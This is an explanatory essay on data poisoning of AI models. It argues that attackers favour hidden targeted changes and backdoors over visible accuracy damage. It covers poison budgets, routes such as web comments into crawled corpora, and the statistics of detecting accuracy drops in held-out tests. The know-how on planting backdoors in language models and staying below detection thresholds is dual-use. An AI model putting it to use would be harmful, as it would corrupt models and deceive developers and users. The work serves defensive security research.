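# Why data poisoners of large AI models avoid visible accuracy damage and prefer hidden, targeted changes

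## What poisoners can aim for, and the argument about what they choose

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker without access to the model can publish a web page, post comments, upload code or submit mislabelled pictures, and wait for a developer to collect them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006. That attack made the whole system less useful, as did the first attacks on spam filters two years later. Researchers have since built attacks that change what a model does in one situation and leave it working normally in nearly all others. A common argument is that anyone poisoning a large AI model today would choose this kind of hidden change, because broad damage takes a lot of poisoned data and shows up in testing.

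### How developers train a model and check it

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A program can pick a token according to those probabilities, add it to the text and run the model again. Repeating these steps produces essays, answers and working code.

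Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Most such text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit whose snapshots each hold billions of pages. Automatic filters remove duplicates and pages that look like junk, but nobody can read more than a small fraction of what remains, which is why poison can get in. After this stage, called pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on smaller collections, such as example answers and human ratings, which NIST also counts as entry points for poison.

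Developers also keep some data out of training and use it to measure how well the model performs on new inputs. *Datasets*, a unit of Google's machine learning course, explains that doing well on examples the model has not trained on is stronger evidence of its fitness than doing well on examples it may have memorised. Many teams hold out two sets, a validation set for use during training and a test set for the end. If the collected data contains poison, a random split will put some of it in the held-out data too, so that data is not guaranteed to be clean.

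The most basic measurement on held-out text is validation loss. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If "all" was the right continuation, a model that gave it 0.44 incurs a loss of 0.82 (with natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.04 incurs 3.2. Averaging over the n tokens of the held-out text gives

validation loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(correct token)

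perplexity = e^(validation loss)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both numbers. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently, according to a later chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, but a developer watching one training run does not have that problem.

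Accuracy is the share of tasks that the model gets right. MMLU, for example, is a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas. For a model that writes code, the equivalent is the share of programming exercises in which its code runs and does what the exercise asked. Loss, perplexity and accuracy are all averages over a held-out set, so they do not change if a fault appears only on inputs missing from that set.

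### Four aims, with a coding assistant as the example

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on public code and web text, and an attacker can get some documents into the collection.

The attacker may want the assistant to be bad at programming, in every language and on every kind of task. This is indiscriminate poisoning, which *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines as an attack that broadly decreases the model's utility. For models that sort inputs into classes, the crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with the wrong labels. For the coding assistant, the attacker could upload thousands of programs that do not do what their comments describe.

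In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants wrong output on chosen inputs, topics or groups, and on little else. For example, a coding assistant might write good code in general but misuse one payment library. Research on image classifiers often uses a much narrower target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) studies attackers who want one particular test image to be classified as a class of their choosing while every other prediction stays the same. NIST describes broader attacks on a whole subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features.

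A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might normally write sound code but insert a security hole when the prompt contains a certain odd comment line. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are unusual because the attacker must both influence the training data and later get the trigger into the input. A trigger that victims type on their own, such as the name of an internal tool, would make the second requirement easier to meet.

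Behavioural poisoning has no trigger. It shifts what the model says or does on some subject, including the facts, opinions or recommendations it gives. For example, a poisoned assistant might suggest one vendor's database whenever a user asks which to install. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small language models on web text mixed with traces of material that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models then tended to give higher probability to statements favouring that company. Behavioural poisoning overlaps with targeted poisoning, since questions about a subject are also a set of chosen inputs. The separate name is useful because many of these shifts affect questions for which no benchmark has an answer key.

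The literature uses these terms loosely, so it is safer to check what an attack does than to rely on its label. For example, NIST classifies one attack on language models as targeted poisoning, although it works only when the query contains a trigger word and so fits the definition of a backdoor equally well. "Degrade" is also used loosely. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to reach a model's users from attackers who want to harm the model itself, but one of their examples of harming the model is making it answer with nonsense when certain phrases appear. So an attacker can want to harm a developer without caring about the model's average score.

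Three quantities recur in experiments on data poisoning. The poison budget is how much poisoned data the attacker can insert, given as a number of documents or a share of the training data. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a set of tests on small image classifiers, label flipping visibly lowered clean accuracy, while backdoors often left it nearly unchanged.

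### Integrity, availability, and one term with two uses

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, who had spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. They separated attacks that alter training, which they named causative, from attacks that only exploit a finished system. Poisoning is causative. They then drew two further distinctions. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the filter, and an availability attack makes the filter block what it should let through. Either can be targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate over a broad class. For a poisoner of a spam filter, that gives four possibilities:

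| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The filter lets one planned spam message through | The filter blocks one particular legitimate message |
| Indiscriminate | The filter lets through any of several spam messages | The filter blocks a large share of normal mail |

To get a sales pitch past a spam filter, the attacker can first send harmless messages made from the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words will learn to treat those words as harmless. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite attack, in which a dishonest company floods people with spam that mentions a competitor's name until their filters start to discard the competitor's real mail.

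In the 2010 scheme, the attack on the competitor is a targeted availability attack. Most writers today would drop the word "availability" because the two distinctions are now treated as one. NIST uses "availability poisoning" for damage across all inputs and classes both targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity attacks. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) concedes in a footnote that this usage is odd, since a model that gives wrong answers everywhere has suffered a large-scale loss of integrity.

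The merger left out a useful point that Barreno and colleagues had stressed: each of their distinctions is a spectrum, especially the one between targeted and indiscriminate attacks. An attack that ruins a coding assistant's work in one minor programming language falls somewhere in the middle, and whether anyone notices depends on how much of that language is in the test.

"Availability attack" also has a second meaning, in which the owner of a set of pictures alters them in order to publish them without letting strangers train on them. The owner adds changes too small to see to every image, so that a model trained on the set performs badly on normal pictures. Many researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples, and *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) belongs to this line of work. Because this work usually assumes that 100% of the training data is poisoned,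 confusing the two meanings can distort the evidence on how much poison an attacker needs.

Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, report that earlier methods for this protection weaken markedly once as little as 20% of the training data is clean. They built a method that still cuts performance by more than 30% when the owner can alter only part of the data, and they describe it as the first to do so. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a newer method that altered 10 to 30% of the images lowered test accuracy only slightly compared with clean training.

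Unlike someone protecting a dataset with invisible changes, the poisoner of a large language model controls only a small part of a huge, otherwise clean collection and need not make each document look almost identical to an innocent original. When the poisoner aims at overall performance, "indiscriminate poisoning" is the better name for the attack. The two settings do get confused. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) write in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that availability attacks on modern networks often require changing a large proportion of the data, and at least one of the two works they cite for this comes from the research on unlearnable examples. A figure from that research shows how hard it is to protect a dataset with invisible changes, so it does not settle how many bad documents would spoil a language model.

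### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting hidden attacks on large models rests on these claims:

1. Lowering a large model's performance across the board takes a lot of poison.
2. Tests on held-out data reveal the fall.
3. A developer who sees the fall can discard the run or repair it before anybody uses the model.
4. A hidden change, whether a narrow error, a backdoor or a shift in behaviour, costs less poison and escapes those tests.

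If all four premises hold, an attacker with limited means who wants to affect a model in use should leave its general performance alone. The argument depends on some premises more than others. Even if broad damage required few resources, it would be futile as long as developers noticed it and discarded the training run. But if tests miss a small decline, an attacker could do a little harm everywhere without being caught, however carefully developers respond to alarms.

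Berghoff and colleagues, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, had set out most of this reasoning by March 2020 in a survey of threats to neural networks and similar systems. They wrote that an attack that raises a model's error in general "can be detected in the testing phase" because accuracy falls. If performance is too low, the developer restarts training and changes the conditions if necessary. A backdoor is very hard to detect because natural data almost never contain the trigger, so overall accuracy stays the same. They also described an intermediate case, in which an attacker degrades a traffic-sign recogniser on stop signs alone. This would affect only a small fraction of the test set, so they advised developers to choose their metrics with care.

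Their survey covers the second and third premises and the half of the fourth about escaping the tests. It does not compare the cost of broad and hidden attacks or draw the conclusion about what attackers will prefer. Its main example is a traffic-sign classifier, which a developer can retrain far more cheaply than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Cinà and colleagues came closer to that conclusion in 2022, for customers who pay an outside firm to train a model. A dishonest trainer has to keep accuracy high or the customer will reject the model, and most indiscriminate attacks would fail that check.

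Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, judged existing indiscriminate attacks relatively ineffective against modern architectures. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* calls it infeasible to cause broad damage by combining many narrow attacks. Souri and colleagues (2024) write that targeted and backdoor attacks generally need a smaller share of the data than indiscriminate attacks and are harder to detect on held-out sets. But they also report that one leading method needed several hundred poisoned images to make a classifier reliably misclassify a single image, and that a leading backdoor method succeeded just over 10% of the time with 25 poisoned images.

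The argument has near-official support from NIST, whose 2025 taxonomy describes availability poisoning as usually detectable through standard performance metrics because it causes a large degradation. That reasoning does not cover attacks that cause a small one. The taxonomy also notes that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples, and that catching an attack only at the testing or deployment stage may be less desirable than preventing it during training. By the testing stage, the developer has already paid for the training run, so a saboteur who wanted only to waste a rival's money has succeeded.

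## How much poison it takes to lower a model's accuracy

Most experiments on the first premise, that broad damage takes a lot of poison, used image classifiers, because researchers can easily train the same small network many times. There is less evidence on language models. A few studies have trained small models on deliberately corrupted text, and one has estimated how much text an outsider could slip into a training corpus.

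### Image classifiers

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, set the benchmark for later attacks. Some earlier experiments had cut the training set to as few as 1,000 images, which made the attacks look stronger because, with poison held at 3%, they grew weaker as the training set grew. Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore used all the training images in two standard datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the training set but could not change the existing images. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the network's design and the training procedure, which is far more than someone posting on the web would know about a commercial model.

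Label flipping barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, by 0.16 percentage points. On MNIST, adding as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of two neural networks by 0.1 points or less.

At a budget of 3%, clean examples outnumber the poison by more than thirty to one, so they dominate the average error that training reduces. A large network also has room to memorise odd examples without changing its answers elsewhere. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, gave this as the reason attacks on overall accuracy tend to work only on simpler models. A linear classifier separates two classes with one straight boundary, so a few outliers can tilt it and change the answers for many ordinary inputs. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Flipping labels at the 3% budget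 lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear method, by 1.52 points and that of a convolutional network by 0.01.

To do better, Lu, Kamath and Yu optimised the poisoned images themselves, treating poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training. At each step, a program estimates how a small change to the poison would alter the trained network and, in turn, its errors on held-out images. It then adjusts the poison to raise those errors. This attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%, after 162 hours of computation on 8 GPUs. The paper lists the need for this much computation as an obstacle to poisoning deeper networks or larger datasets.

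The same three researchers more than doubled the damage a year later. Lu and colleagues began by overwriting the parameters of a trained network directly until it performed badly. They then looked for poisoned images that would make ordinary training end at those bad parameters. Training settles where the average gradient, which is the push that the data exert on the parameters, is zero. The poison therefore has to cancel the push of the clean data:

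g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0

Here g is the average gradient at the bad parameters, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If ε is 0.03, the poison's average push must be about 33 times as strong as that of the clean data. For common classifiers, the loss function limits how hard an example can push in the required direction, so an attacker with too few poisoned examples cannot reach some bad parameters, however the images are designed. For the damaged ResNet-18 used as the target, the estimate that best matched the experiments was 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. The proven lower bound was about a quarter of that.

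An attacker with a smaller budget can still lower accuracy, but by less. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10 under three optimised attacks. A budget of 100% means as many poisoned images as clean ones.

| Attack | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 attack | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient matching, adapted from targeted poisoning | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
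| Gradient cancelling (2023) | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

Gradient cancelling with a 3% poisoning budget left the network with an accuracy of about 81%. It also lowered the accuracy of a larger network, a ResNet-34, by 13.22 points on a harder dataset of 100,000 images. Poisoning a few per cent of the data can therefore be enough to do obvious damage. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) still treated gradient cancelling as the state of the art, and gave 3% as an example of the small budgets usual in this research.

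Those losses shrink when the poison has to look normal. On MNIST, gradient cancelling with 3% poison lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 9.55 points, but by only 5.87 when the poisoned images had to stay within the range of values found in clean ones. A defence called Sever, which removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients, reduced the accuracy loss further, to 4.36 points.

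An attacker who can watch the model train needs even less poison. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker sees the network's current parameters and makes fresh poison at every training step. With 1% poison, training broke down in three out of four runs of a small CIFAR-10 network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. The attack failed to ruin the network when it was trained with Adam, which rescales each update and whose variants are standard for language models. At 1% poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 66.4%, and the network took five or six passes through the data to reach it instead of four. The attack also requires access to the parameters, which someone who leaves text on the web for a crawler to collect does not have.

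### Language models

The simplest way to spoil a language model's training data is to add junk. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. Validation loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the clean loss were 3, a 1% rise would raise perplexity by about 3%. No run collapsed, but noise can make training diverge under some conditions, which *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines.

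Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by noting that random tokens look nothing like real text, so the model can learn to guess blindly after gibberish and still predict normally after English. They prove that a small enough share of noise does not change the best solution at all, assuming no sequence appears in both the noise and the clean data. On four text-classification tasks, average accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 71.3% at every noise level with a linear classifier on top of the model. Noise drawn from a narrow band of tokens gave a lower loss than uniform noise but cut that average to 69.8%. The drop disappeared with a small neural network as the classifier, so it is weak evidence of lasting damage. If their explanation is right, a saboteur would do better with poison that resembles ordinary text, so that the model cannot tell the two apart.

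Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the poison budget. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each alongside a clean twin with the same design, training length and schedule. The poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained a rare character repeated ten times. The assistant then replied with random bytes in one version and with French text in the other. Halder and colleagues tested both twins on clean held-out text and calculated the relative rise in perplexity:

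Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

In this study, ε is the share of all training tokens that are poison. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as ε shrinks. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if a is 1, and a hundredth if a is 2.

The fitted exponents were not whole numbers and drifted as training went on, whereas a simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. In that argument, training on clean data brings the parameters to the bottom of a valley in the loss. A little poison moves them sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and because the bottom is flat, the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional, drifting exponents to directions in which the valley is so shallow that training never reaches the bottom. According to their theory, larger models start with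 an exponent near 1, which then rises. At the end of the planned training, both C and the exponent a were higher for larger models, so larger models are more sensitive when there is a lot of poison, but the harm also shrinks faster as the share of poison falls.

A determined saboteur could probably do more damage than these runs show. The poison contained a rare character string, so the models could learn to misbehave only after that string, and the rise in perplexity on clean text was a side effect. Neither Ru and colleagues nor Halder and colleagues optimised their poison against the model, as the image attacks did. Halder and colleagues also caution that the power law may not hold for very small shares of poison.

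Researchers have solved one case exactly, a regression on artificial data in which each example informs the model about only one of many features. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison everywhere. If each has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones for its feature, and the share of poisoned data determines how many features are affected. For one setting of the model, cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold when clean data is ample, but only tenfold when it is scarce. A language model's training data includes both situations, since some subjects fill millions of pages and others only a handful. If the result carries over to language models, poison can damage accuracy on a thinly covered subject much more easily than it can damage the model's overall accuracy.

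### Getting 300 billion tokens into a corpus

A share of poisoned data that is modest in a laboratory experiment is an enormous amount of text in a large language model's training corpus. Three per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 300 billion tokens, more than 37 times the entire corpus that Ru and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that 3% is the threshold for serious damage to such a model, but even 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens. The amount of poison needed to plant a backdoor does not have to grow with the corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents planted one in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

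The text also has to arrive. A crawler must find the page, software must extract the planted words from it, and the page must then pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues built a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the chance of all this, and applied it to comment sections and other public discussion pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

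0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took archived copies of pages with comments and replaced real comments with poison averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the poison. Next, they ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rule-based checks passed 28.8% of the pages, English-language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of all crawled pages would carry poison into the corpus.

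This is enough for an attacker planting a backdoor, who would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Automated posting could do that. The true figure may be higher, because only about 23% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues catalogued let visitors post without an account. An attacker restricted to those would need to go through more than 800,000 pages. The study used archived pages and sandboxed sites, so it did not test the spam protection of real websites. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

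By the same arithmetic, an attacker could not deliver 300 billion tokens through comments. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so the attacker would need 6 billion comments in the final corpus. With one comment per page and a success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try 4.6 trillion pages, but a Common Crawl snapshot holds only billions. Even with comments of 1,000 tokens each, the attacker would have to try about 230 billion pages, which is still far too many. Controlling a famous site would not be enough either, since all of Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

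Advertisements fail as a way to place text on other people's pages because they load only when a browser runs the page's code. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements were in sealed frames, and none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser. An attacker could instead publish whole websites of machine-written text. The study did not measure that route, though those pages would have to pass the same kinds of filter.

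Filtering removes crude poison especially well. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, poison made of a trigger and garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. To get past this rewriting, a saboteur would need fluent text that is wrong or misleading, in the same enormous quantities.

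An attacker needs much less poison when there is less clean data. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker may more easily saturate the web text of a language with few speakers, which would put models trained for that language at greater risk. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller still. In a set of 100,000 examples, 3% is 3,000 examples, which a single dishonest contractor could write.

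## How held-out tests reveal a fall in accuracy

A developer who has trained a poisoned model can still avoid releasing it if a held-out test reveals a fall in accuracy. Whether the developer can detect the fall depends on its size, the number of test items, the normal variation between training runs, and the scores available for comparison.

### Two attacks on a spam filter

An early experiment showed that held-out data can expose broad poisoning but miss narrow poisoning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a spam score, which rises as the word appears in more spam and falls as it appears in more legitimate mail. It classifies a new message by combining the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate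 mail. If an organisation retrains the filter every week on its incoming mail, anyone who sends the organisation spam can change those scores.

The dictionary attack was indiscriminate. Each attack email contained a whole vocabulary, such as an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam, even in legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 1% of the training set, or about 100 of 10,000 messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The attack emails were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

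In the focused attack, the attacker targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the bid would probably include. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails.

To defend the filter, Nelson and colleagues built a test called Reject On Negative Impact. For each incoming message, the program drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail. It trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compared their errors on the 50. It did this for five separate draws and averaged the results. If the new message caused too many extra errors, the program left it out of training.

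The test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message without a false alarm. Half the mail in the experiment was spam, so each validation set held about 25 legitimate emails, and a dictionary message stopped the filter from correctly delivering more than a quarter of them on average.

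The same test could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explain that a dictionary attack affects mail in general, including the validation set, whereas a focused attack affects a future message.

The dictionary result does not apply directly to large models. One message in a training set of 21 makes up almost 5% of the data, and retraining a word-counting filter takes very little time. But one web page among billions has no measurable effect on a language model, and no developer could retrain the model for every page. Developers can only test the trained model, or checkpoints saved during training, for the combined effect of all the poison.

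### The smallest drop a test can detect

A test set is a sample of all the questions that the developer could have asked, so the measured accuracy depends partly on which questions happened to be in it. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

To compare two models, each tested on its own set of items, the developer combines their standard errors:

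standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The approximation holds when the two accuracies are close. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives these formulas for language models and recommends checking, before running a test, whether it has enough questions to detect the difference in accuracy.

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. But if the true drop is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured drop will fall short of the threshold in half of all tests. For the test to raise the alarm 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives the minimum detectable drop:

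minimum detectable drop ≈ 2.8 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 95% accuracy and a test of 10,000 items:

2.8 · √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

For a model with 60% accuracy and a test of 1,000 items:

2.8 · √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.061, or 6 percentage points

The smaller test accounts for a factor of about 3.2 between these results, and the rest comes from the lower accuracy, because chance variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. For a model that scores 85% on all 15,908 questions of MMLU, the minimum detectable drop is about 1.1 points.

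These figures understate the minimum detectable drop when questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, and a model that gets one question about a passage wrong tends to get others about it wrong too. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, which would also roughly triple the minimum detectable drop.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

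Developers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so much of the chance variation cancels out. What remains comes from the questions on which only one of the models is right. Suppose the old model alone is right on b questions and the new model alone is right on c. If f is the share of questions on which the two disagree in this way, then

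drop = (b − c)/n

standard error of the drop ≈ √(f/n)

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed tests of this kind at Amazon to check whether compressing a language model had harmed it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, they calculate that when two models have accuracies around 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions, ignoring that both answered the same questions overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2. At that rate of disagreement, pairing the answers would reduce the minimum detectable drop in the 1,000-item example from 6 points to 2.8.

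Two of the three versions of the test detected a 0.29-point drop in accuracy in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, using 20,282 questions from several benchmarks. When a smaller Llama model was rerun without changes or moved to other hardware, tiny rounding differences changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but none of the tests detected a drop.

The three versions combine benchmarks differently. In simulations, pooling all the questions worked best when the model had become worse at everything, as it would after an indiscriminate attack. When accuracy had fallen on only one benchmark, looking for the most significant drop on any single benchmark worked better.

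A compressed model is a near copy of the original, so the two rarely disagree. Models from separate training runs disagree more often, so pairing their answers question by question helps less. Even with pairing, a small test can miss a real difference in accuracy. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has only 164 exercises. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points on it to be statistically significant at the 5% level without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If each model answers every exercise many times and the developer averages the results, the required difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

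### Two poisoned image classifiers

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, label flipping lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures by 0.16 points, and an optimised attack lowered it by 5.54 points. The clean network scored 94.95% on the 10,000 test images, so the smallest detectable drop is almost exactly 0.9 points, as in the first worked example. The drop from the optimised attack was six times that size. The drop from label flipping was only about half a standard error, and detecting it reliably with separate test sets would take roughly 290,000 images.

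Those calculations cover the choice of test images but not the randomness of training. Two runs with the same data and settings produce different networks if they start from different random seeds. The seed is the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Label flipping therefore did about as much harm as a change of seed.

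Most of this variation was luck with particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in two, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. A larger test set would therefore remove most of the variation. With the existing 10,000 images, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, so the smallest drop a developer could detect on the same images is about 0.6 points. A developer with a clean network for comparison would still miss the label flipping but would easily catch the optimised attack.

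### The noise floor of language models

Language model scores also vary when nothing is wrong, some of them considerably. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points between those checkpoints. A one-point fall between consecutive checkpoints on that benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of poisoning.

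Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of this size, varying the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs also tended to vary a lot between the final checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore estimate a benchmark's noise floor from existing checkpoints, without training the model again.

Averaging several checkpoints reduces the noise. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Based on single predictions on the same tasks, one run led by 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

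Fine-tuning can be even noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-item test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training method, and they had to abandon five earlier conclusions. Three runs are too few to show how often a score drops this much, but a developer who had done only one run could easily mistake a five-point loss from poisoned fine-tuning data for the effect of an unlucky seed.

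Validation loss is usually steadier than accuracy because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.26 and the next most likely option 0.25. If a small change in the parameters swaps these numbers, the score on that question falls from 1 to 0, although the loss rises by only 0.04. Accuracy can also stay the same when the model gets worse. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gets the question right, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

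Heineman and colleagues scored benchmarks in bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. To measure how clearly each benchmark separates models, they divided the spread of scores among different models by the variation between one model's final checkpoints. When they replaced the pass rate with bits per byte, this ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who watches the loss on correct answers can therefore notice a general decline well before it shows clearly in the pass rate.

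### No clean twin to compare with

The comparisons so far require a second model that is known to be clean. Researchers who study poisoning can train one, as Halder and colleagues did for each of their poisoned language models, but Heineman and colleagues note that training several large models is too expensive in most development work. Even with enough money, a developer who does not know which documents are poisoned cannot remove them to train a clean version.

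A developer can instead forecast how well the large model should do. The usual method is to train a series of smaller models and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to the amount of computation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form:

predicted loss = floor + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the computation spent on training. The developer estimates the floor, A and α from the small models and extends the curve to the large model's size. If the large model's loss is well above the curve, something may have gone wrong.

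The forecast's own error adds to the noise in the test. Heineman and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. On four tasks, including MMLU, the predictions were off by about 2 to 3% of the true score. For a score of 60%, a 3% error is 1.8 points. Forecasts of loss can be more accurate. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), curves fitted to 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of larger models with average errors of 0.79% and 1.34%, depending on the curve.

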